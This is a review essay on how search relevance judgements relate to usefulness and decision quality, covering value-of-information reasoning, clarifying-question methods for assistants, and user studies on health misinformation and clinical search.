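The formula assumes that the reader knows the payoffs, the initial probabilities and the reliability of the source, and that she updates her estimate correctly. If all this holds and getting the answer takes no money, time or effort, its value cannot be negative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of this well-known result. The expected payoff of any fixed action, averaged over all the answers that might arrive, is the same as it was before she asked. She could therefore ignore the answer and do as well as before, and choosing the best action for each answer does at least as well on average. If no possible answer would change her action, the answer's value is zero.

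The shop's page did harm because she misjudged how reliable it was. Someone who knew that everybody got a yes would have ignored the page and lost only the time spent reading it.

Few people could supply the numbers the formula needs. The migraine sufferer may not know how many headaches she would accept to avoid an upset stomach. The formula also starts from a fixed list of options. If an answer mentions a preventive drug she has never heard of, an analyst has to add the drug to the list before the calculation can show the benefit of telling her.

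Other benefits don't depend on changing the decision at hand. The migraine sufferer wouldn't have taken the tablets anyway, but a clear no from a good source might end weeks of wondering. The page on nerve cells might help her follow a neurologist's explanation next year. An analyst could include these benefits in the payoffs, but would have to put a number on peace of mind and predict which later decisions the knowledge would affect. A reader who gives the background page a high rating may just be reporting that she learned something.

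### Labelling relevance and usefulness separately

Labelling usefulness is easier than calculating the value of information, because it requires no probabilities or payoffs. For *UsefulBench*, Schimanski, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) had three professional analysts read 15 companies' sustainability reports and pick out passages relating to 64 queries, on subjects such as energy efficiency and carbon footprints. The analysts rated each passage from 0 to 2 for relevance and again for usefulness, and settled disagreements in a meeting. A passage was highly relevant if it dealt directly with the subject, and highly useful if it contained something an analyst could use, such as a specific number, a concrete achievement or a detailed plan. For a query about a company's CO2 emissions, a paragraph on why emissions matter is relevant, but only the emissions figure answers the question.

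The table shows how the two labels combined for the 1,061 passages.

| | Not useful | Partly useful | Highly useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly relevant | 87 | 133 | 22 |
| Highly relevant | 9 | 243 | 400 |

Of the 652 highly relevant passages, 252 (39%) were less than highly useful. In one of them, Microsoft wrote that it works to create devices with less waste and carbon impact, but gave no details. But only 22 of the 422 highly useful passages were less than highly relevant, which supports using relevance as a first filter. One of the 22 gave figures for a project supporting women in India, for a query mainly about equal opportunity among a company's own staff. The analysts were looking for useful material, so an ordinary list of search results may well contain a larger share of passages that are relevant but not useful.

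Schimanski and colleagues then had search systems rank all the passages in the reports, and scored the top ten results against each set of labels. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the best-labelled passages are near the top. All six systems that rank by similarity between query and passage scored slightly higher on relevance than on usefulness. The best of them scored 0.497 on relevance and 0.478 on usefulness. When the researchers asked the language model GPT-4.1 to rate each quality directly, its scores were almost equal, at 0.465 for relevance and 0.464 for usefulness. It was no better at finding useful passages than the best similarity-based system.

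Two of the analysts reviewed 50 cases in which GPT-4.1 and the human label disagreed. They agreed that the model was plainly wrong in 60% and that another 28% were ambiguous or depended on expert knowledge that the instructions had left out. For example, the analysts knew that a company guideline encouraging video calls was a way of reducing business travel. Newer models may do better.

The usefulness labels are still judgements made from reading the passages, although the labellers knew what the passages were for. Nobody measured whether a decision about any of these companies improved. An exact emissions figure would get the top label even if it had no value to the person deciding because she already knew it.

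### Choosing a question by its value

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use the value of information more directly, to decide whether an assistant should ask a clarifying question or answer at once. In their method, which they call REVOIR, a language model first proposes several interpretations of the user's request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's reply under each interpretation, revises the weights, drafts an answer and scores it. The average score after the replies, minus the cost to the user of reading the question and replying, is the value of asking. The assistant asks only if this is higher than the value of answering now. (The paper uses "value of information" for the average score after the reply. The gain in the usual sense is the difference between that and the score for answering at once.)

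If the migraine sufferer asks how much magnesium to take, it may be worth asking "Do you take any other medicines?" because her reply could change the answer from a dose to a warning. Her reply to "When did your migraines start?" might reveal a lot about her and still lead to the same answer. A common alternative is to choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much the reply should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. An assistant that does this may ask when her migraines started because it is unsure of the date.

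The researchers tested both approaches on ambiguous factual questions, using the small language model Llama-3.1-8B. Over a range of limits on how much the user had to read and write, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions per conversation. The version based on information gain reached at most 0.540, and its score didn't improve as it went on to ask up to nine questions. Answering without asking scored 0.495. The highest score, 0.564, came from a method that generated 20 candidate responses at each turn and took a majority vote on whether to ask, but it needed much more computation than REVOIR.

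In a second test, the assistant had to plan cooking tasks around preferences the user had not stated, such as using non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

When the researchers let the user correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions. A correction can supply the same information as a reply to a question, so answering first is sometimes more efficient. That makes sense for a film recommendation, but much less for a magnesium dose, which the user may take before anyone corrects it. REVOIR can account for this only if someone specifies how much harm the wrong answer would do.

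All the users in these experiments were simulated. In the factual test, language models played the users and scored the answers, and the assistant relied on its own estimate of how well an answer would fit each interpretation. In 72 of 89 cases, human checkers agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer. Real users might also check an answer less carefully once an assistant has asked them something, as participants did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. REVOIR counts the words a user has to read and write as a drawback of asking, but not the errors she may miss afterwards.

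## Do relevance judgements predict how well searchers do?

The magnesium example shows that an answer can be relevant and still not help with a decision. In practice, relevant answers might usually help, because many pages on the right topic are also correct. Researchers can test this by having people search and scoring how well they do. Some compare a searcher's own ratings with how well she does. Others compare people using two search systems that score differently on a test collection.

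### Ratings and correct answers

In *Is Relevance Relevant?*, Coiera and Vickland (2008) directly tested whether searchers' relevance ratings predicted the correctness of their final answers. For each of four health questions that a patient might ask, 227 university students gave an answer, searched with one of two randomly assigned search engines, rated the relevance of each document they retrieved, and answered again.

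The ratings had little or no power to predict which students would answer correctly after searching. Students did significantly better with one engine than with the other, but the ratings didn't distinguish between them, so a company that looked only at ratings would have had no reason to choose the better engine. The ratings were modestly predictive only when the question was easy and the students already knew a good deal about it. This is probably because someone who knows the subject can recognise when a page is wrong and rate it lower, while a beginner can judge little more than its topic and style.

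Coiera and Vickland concluded that relevance ratings on their own have little or no value for designing a general-purpose search engine. They said experts' ratings might be useful for decisions within the experts' abilities, and suggested measuring instead whether users can complete the task.

One limit of the design is that a single right or wrong answer is a noisy measure of what someone learned, because a student can guess correctly or misread a good page. Noise in either measure weakens the correlation between them. By a standard formula, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Noise may therefore be part of why the ratings don't predict answers better, although noise in the ratings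 would still be a problem for anyone who wanted to use them.

The ratings and the answers also measure different things. A student might read three poor pages and one that answers the question, and so give a low average rating but a correct answer. Another might give a high rating to a page that confirms what she already knew. Both could be rating the pages honestly.

Finally, the students were answering someone else's questions, with nothing at stake for their own health. Each question had one correct answer, whereas the right choice about magnesium depends on the person. The experiment also provides no evidence about paid assessors' judgements, which separate studies have examined. Researchers have since run similar tests on AI assistants' answers.

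### Better scores, similar results

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, first looked for a ranking formula that did much better than a standard baseline in laboratory tests. On 14 old TREC topics, a formula of the Okapi type achieved an average precision of 0.39, compared with the baseline's 0.21, an improvement of 81%. The researchers then asked 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search a *Financial Times* archive on six new topics, three with each formula, for up to 20 minutes a topic.

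For one topic, the searchers had to find as many countries as they could that import Cuban sugar and save a document for each. Their score was instance recall, the share of all known instances (here, countries) that their saved documents covered. It averaged 0.33 with the baseline and 0.39 with Okapi. This 18% improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

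When Hersh and colleagues reran the laboratory test on the six new topics, Okapi's advantage was only 17.6%, almost the same as the searchers' improvement. The experiment had too few people and topics to distinguish an 18% benefit from no benefit. Many later papers nevertheless cite it as evidence that laboratory gains don't help users.

In a follow-up by Turpin and Hersh (2001), *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, 24 people looked up the answers to six factual questions. The two systems had mean average precision (average precision averaged over topics) of 0.27 and 0.35. People who used the higher-scoring system did not answer significantly more questions.

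Later experiments covered more topics and used artificial result lists, so researchers could set the quality of the results exactly. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) summarises two of these experiments. In one, Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005) had 33 people search for facts on 45 topics. The lists scored from 0.50 to 0.98 on bpref, which is based on how often relevant documents rank above irrelevant ones. People saved significantly more correct facts when the score rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and from 0.90 to 0.98, but not when it rose from 0.80 to 0.90.

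Turpin and Scholer (2006) gave 30 people lists of search results on 50 topics, with mean average precision from 0.55 to 0.95. List quality had no significant relationship with how long people took to find one relevant document, and only a small effect on how many they found in five minutes. A list that scores 0.55 often has a relevant document near the top, so a better list can save little time for someone who needs only one.

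In a further study, Huuskonen and Vakkari (2008) followed 42 medical students who searched the medical database Medline for an essay. Teachers marked the finished essays on four dimensions, and on three of them the marks had no association with the precision or recall of the students' searches. Järvelin (2009), in *Explaining User Performance in Information Retrieval*, reviews most of this evidence and concludes that the usual scores are only weakly related to human performance. He argues that a new ranking method or scoring formula won't help unless researchers measure the search process and the outcome of the task as well as the list of results.

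### How searchers compensate

One explanation for these results is that people work harder when a search engine works badly. Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation* (2008), tested this by secretly degrading Google's results. They paid 36 people to search on 12 topics for "good information sources" that an imaginary boss could use, and promised 40 dollars to whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones. For the middle four topics, a third of the participants still saw normal results. Another third saw a list that began at Google's 300th result, presented as if it were the top of the ranking. For the remaining third, the starting point varied from query to query but was usually also the 300th result.

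One of the researchers judged every source that participants had marked as good, without knowing which system had supplied it. Neither degraded group differed significantly from the control group in the number of good sources per search or in the time spent. Participants in both degraded groups marked a larger share of the good sources that appeared on their screens, which suggests they looked through the lists more carefully. Those who always received low-ranked results also typed more queries per minute.

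Smith and Kantor conclude that the degraded groups were as successful as the control group, but their data don't quite establish that. Relative to the control group, the number of good sources found per search fell by an estimated 0.60 in one degraded group and 0.35 in the other, when the average search found only 1.7. The margins of error included both no loss and a loss of more than half. In the group with consistently poor results, the share of bad sources among those that participants marked as good rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group, so the boss would have had more bad advice to sort out if he had relied on their list.

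Searchers can compensate effectively by typing another query. Järvelin describes a simulation by Keskustalo and colleagues in which the goal was to find one highly relevant document. A single long query succeeded on 95% of topics if the simulated searcher read up to 50 results. When the searcher started with one word, added another after each failure and read only the first page of results each time, it succeeded on 87% of topics within five queries. Many of these short queries scored badly by themselves, so a test that scores one query at a time would underestimate what the searcher can achieve.

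In Turpin and Hersh's question-answering experiment, people with the weaker system answered about as many questions but typed three times as many queries. This extra effort matters even if the answers are equally good, but ordinary scores ignore it. Järvelin proposes counting the keywords, queries, results and further pages that a searcher has to deal with, alongside the relevant documents she finds. With a poor search engine, the migraine sufferer might search for twenty minutes instead of five and reach the same decision. She can compensate like this only if she notices that the results are poor, which is easy when they are off topic but much harder when they are on topic and wrong.

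### Evidence that better scores do help

Al-Maskari and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed a real benefit because a system's quality varies so much between topics. For each of 56 TREC topics, they picked the engines with the highest and lowest average precision from a set of three. Fifty-six students each searched on eight topics, four with the better engine and four with the worse. They had seven minutes per topic to save as many relevant documents as they could, and the interface looked the same throughout.

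The students saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.21 with the worse one. With the better engine, they also typed fewer queries, found their first relevant document sooner and were more satisfied. All these differences were statistically significant. The researchers then divided the topics into four groups of 14 according to the gap between the two engines' scores. The table lists the worse engine's results first, and an asterisk marks a significant difference.

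| Gap in average precision | Average precision | Relevant documents saved | Satisfaction (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.05, 0.47 | 3.16, 5.00* | 2.21, 2.35 |
| Second largest | 0.04, 0.19 | 2.18, 4.08* | 2.20, 2.70* |
| Third largest | 0.07, 0.12 | 1.87, 2.49* | 1.72, 2.31* |
| Smallest | 0.02, 0.03 | 1.61, 1.98 | 2.04, 2.29 |

The number of documents saved followed the scores well. Satisfaction followed them less closely and did not differ significantly between engines, even in the group with the largest gap. Students could apparently work much better with one engine without being much more satisfied with it.

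Smucker and Jethani (2010), in *Human Performance and Retrieval Precision Revisited*, also found a strong relationship between precision and performance. Their search tasks were tightly controlled and the interface allowed few interactions, so participants had little opportunity to compensate for a poor system. This fits the idea that compensation hides a poor system's effect. They also found that people judged relevance differently depending on the precision of the results they saw. Together with ordinary disagreement between assessors, this can make the measured benefit of higher precision smaller than expected.

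For *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (2010), Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues recruited many people online, showed them rankings from a wide range of systems and asked which they preferred. People generally preferred the systems that scored higher on a test collection. Their preferences matched nDCG best, a score that uses graded relevance judgements and gives more weight to results near the top. A smaller study by Huffman and Hochster, which Al-Maskari and colleagues also describe, found that people were more satisfied with a search when the first three results were more relevant. These findings support using test collections to predict what people will like. They don't directly show what people achieve, because a preference between two lists is itself a judgement people make by reading them.

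### Why the experiments disagree

The results conflict partly because the size of the difference in quality varied. When Al-Maskari and colleagues grouped their topics by relative difference instead, the benefit to searchers was no longer significant in the group where the better engine scored about 30% higher. The systems in the question-answering experiment also differed by about 30%, and those in the Cuban sugar experiment by less. Neither experiment had enough participants to detect a small benefit reliably.

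The size of the differences between lists can't explain Turpin and Scholer's results, because their lists differed enormously. Their worst list scored 0.55, far better than the average "good" engine in the study by Al-Maskari and colleagues, which scored 0.20. People may benefit much more when results improve from bad to adequate than when they improve from good to excellent. The lists in the Allan experiment partly fit this pattern, but the renewed benefit above 0.90 doesn't.

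The task also matters, because each additional relevant document helps only a searcher who has to find everything, like Soergel's doctor. In Turpin and Scholer's study, the same lists had a small effect on how many documents people found and no effect on how long they took to find the first one.

The choice of outcome may matter most for decisions. Al-Maskari and colleagues counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had also marked it as relevant. Their result therefore shows that an engine that ranks these relevant documents highly helps people save them. That isn't trivial, because the students wrote their own queries and could have overlooked or rejected the documents. But the system's score and the students' score come from the same judgements, so any error in those judgements affects both. If the assessors had marked a shop's page on magnesium as relevant, the engine would have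 got credit for finding it and the student for saving it.

Studies that score an answer or an essay avoid this problem, and they are also the ones that found little or no relationship. The pattern is suggestive, but these studies differ in other ways, including their size, and a finished essay depends on writing and reasoning as well as on search. We can reasonably expect the relationship to weaken as the outcome gets further from the documents, as Coiera's chain of information, decision and outcome implies, but these experiments can't establish by how much.

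### Relevance, usefulness and satisfaction

If relevance is too distant from the searcher's task, a judgement of usefulness might be a better measure. *When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports the laboratory study behind Liu's baggage example. The searchers in that study also said how satisfied they were. A score based on usefulness correlated better with their satisfaction than one based on the assessors' relevance judgements.

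In this comparison, the searchers rated usefulness while outsiders rated relevance, so the improvement could come from the question or from the person answering it. Jiang, He and colleagues point out this problem in *Understanding Ephemeral State of Relevance* (2017) and avoid it by having the same 28 people give every rating. Each person spent ten minutes searching on each of four assigned tasks. They said how much useful information they had got from each page after reading it. When the session was over, they looked at each page again for at least 30 seconds and rated its usefulness for the task and its relevance to the topic.

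Usefulness was still more closely related to the searchers' experience than topical relevance was, so part of the benefit comes from asking a better question. Collecting the ratings during the search added little more for the extra trouble. The immediate ratings depended heavily on whether the information was new to the reader (a correlation of 0.70). Jiang and colleagues also warn that searchers may misjudge a page's credibility during the search. This is a serious weakness in a rating meant to predict decisions, since the shop's page in the magnesium example did harm only because the reader trusted it too much.

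Both studies measured outcomes by how the searchers felt about the search, including how well they thought they had done. *Understanding and Predicting Usefulness Judgment in Web Search* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to measuring the result of the task. Students searched for answers to questions such as which cancer treatments are most common, rated the pages they visited from 1 to 4 for usefulness, and then wrote an answer. The researchers calculated how similar the words on each page were to the query and to the student's final answer. The usefulness ratings had almost no correlation with similarity to the query (0.06) and a moderate one with similarity to the answer (0.34). The correlation with similarity to the answer rose to 0.41 when the researchers counted only the words that an eye-tracker showed the student had looked at.

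So the students seem to have called a page useful when it supplied material for their answer. Usefulness in this sense is closer to a page's effect on a decision than topical relevance is, and the students gave less credit to a page that only repeated an earlier one. But the analysis doesn't account for whether the answers were correct, so a page that persuaded a student of something false, which she then wrote down, would count as useful. Time spent on a page has the same limitation. It had a correlation of 0.57 with the usefulness ratings, and search companies can record it without asking anyone.

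### Agreement between assessors

Voorhees found that rankings stayed stable despite assessors' disagreements. This is good evidence of reliability, the extent to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the extent to which it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here would be how well a system serves its users.

The ranking of systems can stay stable when assessors disagree, because many of their disagreements cancel out. A strict assessor marks fewer documents as relevant for every system, which lowers all the scores without favouring any system. Other disagreements favour one system on one topic and a rival on the next, so averaging over topics shrinks their effect. If they shift the difference between two systems' scores by about 0.2 on a typical topic, they shift the average difference over 50 independent topics by only 0.2 / √50, or about 0.03.

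Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the assessors share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that search engine B serves people better than engine A by 0.05 on an ideal scale of usefulness. Engine A returns more shop pages, and every assessor marks these as relevant because they discuss magnesium and migraine. This adds 0.15 to A's score. The assessors will then report that A is better by 0.10, give or take 0.03. Another panel would almost certainly agree, and testing more topics would only make the assessors more confident of the wrong ranking.

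Voorhees's result removes one possible objection to test collections, because completely unreliable judgements couldn't predict anything. To find out whether the assessors share an error, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on assessors' views of relevance, such as whether people answer correctly after searching. Researchers will still learn little from that standard if nearly all the relevant pages are correct, so some experimenters deliberately vary whether the results are correct.

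## Why can a relevant result lead to a worse decision?

A page can be on topic and still be false. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) measured how such pages affect decisions by controlling how many of them people saw.

### Mostly correct and mostly incorrect results

The researchers asked 60 students whether each of ten medical treatments works, such as melatonin for jet lag or cinnamon for diabetes. The students could answer that it helps, that it doesn't or that the evidence is inconclusive. According to Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of clinical evidence, five of the treatments work and five don't, so "inconclusive" was always wrong. The researchers called a decision harmful only if it was the opposite of the truth, because someone who thinks the evidence is inconclusive will probably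 look further.

Each student judged two of the treatments without any search results. For each of the other eight, she saw a list of ten results, all about the treatment, and could open any of them but not type a new query. Half of the lists contained eight correct pages and two incorrect ones, and the other half contained two correct pages and eight incorrect ones. The first correct page was ranked either first or third.

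| Search results | Place of first correct page | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of ten correct | 1st | 70% | 6% |
| Eight of ten correct | 3rd | 59% | 13% |
| None | | 43% | 20% |
| Eight of ten incorrect | 1st | 23% | 35% |
| Eight of ten incorrect | 3rd | 23% | 41% |

Overall, mostly correct lists raised the share of correct decisions from 43% to 65%, and mostly incorrect lists lowered it to 23%. Someone choosing at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. The position of the first correct page in the list had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance.

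An assessor who judged only the topic would mark every page in every list as relevant. Both kinds of list would then have a precision at ten of 1.0, although the mostly incorrect lists lowered students' accuracy by 20 percentage points and the other kind raised it by 22. Students would have done better without the mostly incorrect lists, as with the shop's page in the magnesium example. White and Hassan, whom Pogacar and colleagues cite, found that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results for queries about treatments said that the treatment helps, so a real search about a treatment that doesn't help may return a mostly incorrect list.

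Even the worst lists had a correct page in the top three. Students opened an average of 3.7 pages when they made correct decisions and 3.0 when they made harmful ones, so reading more may have protected them. Prior knowledge also helped a little. With mostly incorrect lists, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest, although the researchers chose this grouping after looking at the data. Because the lists were fixed, students also couldn't try another query, which is how the searchers in Smith and Kantor's experiment made up for poor results. Real searchers might therefore do better than these students, provided they suspect that something is wrong.

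### Gains and losses among clinicians

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate page. Medical professionals searching the research literature should see fewer false claims than students on the open web, but searching still leads some of them to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

In *Do Online Information Retrieval Systems Help Experienced Clinicians Answer Clinical Questions?* (Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling, 2005), 75 doctors and specialist nurses answered eight questions before and after using an online search system. One question, listed in *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, was whether current evidence supports inserting drainage tubes in the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, and the expected answer was no.

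In *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?*, Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2020) used a similar design with 109 participants, of whom 85 were final-year medical students and the rest doctors and nurses. The participants answered 16 questions from their own knowledge, then again with a search engine covering about 730,000 medical articles. They had three, six or nine minutes to search for each answer.

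| | Westbrook and colleagues | Van der Vegt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 600 | 1,653 |
| Correct before searching | 29% | 34% |
| Correct after searching | 50% | 54% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 33% | 31% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 7% | 11% |

Searching produced a net gain of about 20 percentage points in both experiments, but it also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In the later experiment, 513 answers changed from wrong to right and 189 from right to wrong. Those 189 were a third of the answers that participants had got right before searching. In the experiment by Westbrook's team, the share was about a quarter. In a smaller study by McKibbon and Fridsma, 23 clinicians used whatever electronic sources they preferred. About 11% of their answers changed from right to wrong, and the number of correct answers rose only from 18 to 19 out of 46.

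Some of these losses may come from guessing rather than from what people read. Someone who guessed correctly the first time may guess differently the second time, and none of these experiments had a group that answered twice without searching. Guessing also inflates the number of answers that changed from wrong to right. Pogacar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing decisions made with and without search results, so their experiment is better evidence that search results cause errors.

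### Misreading a useful document

Van der Vegt and colleagues also asked participants to rate the relevance of each document they opened, and used the ratings to find out where wrong answers came from. If someone gave a document the top rating, "essential", and then changed a wrong answer to a right one, they called it a turning-point document. If someone rated a document essential and then answered wrongly, they called it a derailing document.

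Some documents belonged to both groups because different people rated the same document as essential and reached opposite conclusions. Of the 767 wrong answers after searching, 272 came from participants who had opened more of the main turning-point documents than derailing ones. These participants had found material that had put other people right, but still answered incorrectly.

Van der Vegt and colleagues conclude that interpreting documents correctly matters more than the quality of the search engine. Part of this conclusion is circular, since they graded a participant's interpretation as poor only when her answer was wrong. Their comparison of two ranking algorithms is firmer evidence. The better algorithm had a precision at ten of 0.48 on a test collection, compared with 0.36 for the other, but participants were right about as often with either (54% and 53% of the time). When participants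 had only three minutes, significantly fewer of their answers changed from right to wrong with the better algorithm (10%, compared with 16%). The researchers made many such comparisons, so this difference could be a fluke.

The experiment can't show how often participants misread a document and how often the documents conflicted. The migraine sufferer, for example, might read a sound trial of magnesium and overlook that it excluded people who take blood-pressure tablets, or read two sound trials with different results and remember the more encouraging one.

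### Searches that confirm a false belief

Readers usually start with an opinion. When Pogacar's students were shown search results, they correctly judged whether a treatment helps in 55% of cases where it does, but in only 33% of cases where it doesn't. Pogacar and colleagues suggest that people want treatments to work. The web pages in the study may also have contributed to the difference. The researchers couldn't always find enough pages saying that a treatment doesn't work, so they sometimes used pages that only listed its side effects, which gave students weaker grounds for saying it doesn't help.

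Pogacar and colleagues didn't ask students what they believed beforehand, because students might then have stuck to their first answer rather than admit a mistake. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) did ask participants this in three of the five experiments in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They showed Americans popular news articles, most published in the previous two or three days, and asked whether each was true. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles.

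In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. Searching raised the share of people who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, or 19% in relative terms. In the second experiment, each person rated an article, searched, and rated it again, and the share rose by 7.1 points. After searching, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated the article as false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false. The increase was similar three to six months after publication (6.6 points) and for articles about Covid-19 (6.7 points).

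In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded people's Google results through a browser extension. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase occurred among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable news sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than those who hadn't searched. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't control who saw which results.

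The wording of the query may explain much of the difference. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the queries containing that phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, while none of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Across all the false articles, 77% of queries that repeated an article's headline or web address returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. Reliable news outlets seldom use the distinctive phrases of a false story, so a search for those phrases finds other sites that repeat the story. Each of those pages closely matches the query, and together they can look like independent confirmation. If the migraine sufferer types "why magnesium cures migraine", she may get pages based on the same assumption.

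Searching also increased belief in true articles, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. It seems partly to make people more accepting in general, like the clarifying questions that Zheng and colleagues studied. If so, whether searching does more good than harm depends on how many of the articles people check are false. In the second experiment, though, belief in false articles rose by 7.1 points, while belief in true ones rose by only 2.1, which could be due to chance.

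Searching doesn't always have this effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of false videos before and after searching the internet, and their average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were already sceptical, and some claims may have been debunked more than others by the time people searched.

### More confidence than accuracy

Searching can make people more accurate on average but leave them too confident in the answers they still get wrong. In *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, Lau and Coiera (2008) asked university students up to six health questions, such as whether evidence supports taking vitamin C to prevent colds. The students answered, said how confident they were, searched three established health sources and answered again. The analysis covers 928 pairs of answers from 211 students.

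The share of correct answers rose from 61% to 82%. Students changed 237 answers from wrong to right and 44 from right to wrong, a better ratio than in either of the larger clinician experiments. But confidence rose for both wrong and right answers. Students were confident or very confident in 55% of their wrong answers before searching and in 82% afterwards. For correct answers, the figure rose from 62% to 95.5%.

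The number of confident wrong answers fell from 199 to 137 after searching, because far fewer answers were wrong. Confident answers were also more likely to be right than before (84% compared with 64%). Lau and Coiera's warning that confidence is not a good indicator of correctness is therefore too strong for the group as a whole. It applies better to people who are still wrong after searching, because they probably won't be able to tell from how certain they feel. Among students who were wrong both times and reported their confidence, 56 out of 108 had become more confident and only 15 had become less confident. Lau and Coiera excluded anyone who answered "don't know" after searching, so the figures may overstate how sure searchers become.

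Misplaced confidence makes people harder to correct. After students gave their second answer, Lau and Coiera showed them how earlier participants had answered the same question. The students then changed 34% of the answers they were unsure of, but only 6% of those they were confident in.

*Can Emergency Medicine Residents Reliably Use the Internet to Answer Clinical Questions?* reports a test of 33 trainee emergency doctors. When they used Google, their correct answers rose from 32% to 59%, incorrect answers rose from 28% to 33%, and unsure answers fell from 40% to 8%. Searching improved the doctors' knowledge overall, but an unsure doctor can ask a colleague, while one who is confidently wrong may treat the patient based on that answer. Whether searching was worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm the additional wrong answers would do, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

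Confidence could also distort relevance ratings. A reader who feels that a page has answered her question has reason to rate it highly, even if the answer is wrong. This may be one reason ratings predicted correct answers so poorly in Coiera and Vickland's experiment.

### Three judgements for each document

Two years after Pogacar's experiment, TREC added a Decision Track, one of its competitions for testing research groups' search systems. Smucker, who had worked on the experiment, helped coordinate the track. According to NIST's *Overview*, the track aims to encourage search methods that help people make better decisions and to develop ways of predicting, from the results people see, how good their decisions will be.

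The topics in NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020) were questions about treatments, such as "Can exercises treat scoliosis?" A document was relevant to this topic if it discussed whether exercises can help, even if its answer was wrong. The assessors therefore made up to three judgements about each document. They first rated its relevance from 0 to 2. If it was at least relevant, they also recorded whether it was credible and whether it presented the treatment as effective, ineffective or inconclusive, or gave no information on effectiveness.

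A document counted as correct if its claim about the treatment matched accepted medical opinion. Assessors only had to identify what the page claimed, so they didn't need to know whether exercises help with scoliosis. They judged credibility separately, so a professional-looking page could still count as incorrect and an amateur's blog as correct.

TREC told participants that it was better to rank an irrelevant page above an incorrect one. Ordinary relevance scores can't reflect this preference, because they give no document less than zero. Pogacar and colleagues had proposed giving incorrect documents a negative value, since an incorrect document can undo the benefit of a correct one. TREC planned to score systems with measures that use all three judgements, and to compare the results with ordinary relevance scores.

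Penalising incorrect pages changes how lists rank. Suppose, for illustration, that each correct page scores 1, each irrelevant page 0 and each incorrect page −1, and that a list's score is the average over its ten pages. Pogacar's mostly correct lists would score 0.6, the mostly incorrect ones −0.6, and a list of ten irrelevant pages 0. These scores put the experiment's conditions in the right order, if ten irrelevant pages are about as useful as no results. Precision would give both of Pogacar's lists a perfect score and the irrelevant list the lowest score.

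The organisers also planned an experiment in which searchers would make a decision after being given fixed lists of results from the competing systems. Research groups would then try to predict those decisions from the lists and the assessors' judgements. The 2019 data that NIST published contain judgements for 50 topics and the accepted medical opinions, but no decisions by searchers. The track ran annually until at least 2022 and was renamed Health Misinformation.

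### Can correctness labels replace observed decisions?

If assessors can label correctness, researchers may not need to observe decisions. Correctness labels have the same practical advantages as relevance judgements, and even the invented score above ranks Pogacar's lists correctly. For questions with a settled answer, adding correctness probably removes the largest error in judging by topical relevance, which is giving a false page the same credit as a true one.

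Labelling pages for correctness doesn't remove the other sources of error. Lau and Coiera's students searched only established health sources, and the participants in the study by van der Vegt and colleagues searched medical research articles, yet both groups changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Whether someone misreads a page depends partly on the reader, which a correctness label doesn't cover. If one person corrects her answer after reading a document and another changes a correct answer to a wrong one, no single label can describe the document's effect on both of them.

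The same mixture of pages also had different effects on different questions. With eight correct pages out of ten, Pogacar's students were right about dental sealants 83% of the time but about cinnamon for diabetes only 38%. Chance accounts for some of this difference, since only 24 students saw each treatment with mostly correct results. Prior beliefs probably do too, because without any results 67% were right about sealants and only 50% about cinnamon. Mostly incorrect results even seemed to help with one treatment, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Only one of 12 students correctly said without searching that caffeine helps with asthma, while a quarter of those who saw mostly incorrect results got it right, perhaps because they found one of the two correct pages.

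Like relevance judgements, correctness labels don't show whether a page will lead a particular reader to a good decision when the best decision depends on the person. A page that correctly describes magnesium's average benefit could still lead someone with failing kidneys to take a supplement that harms her.

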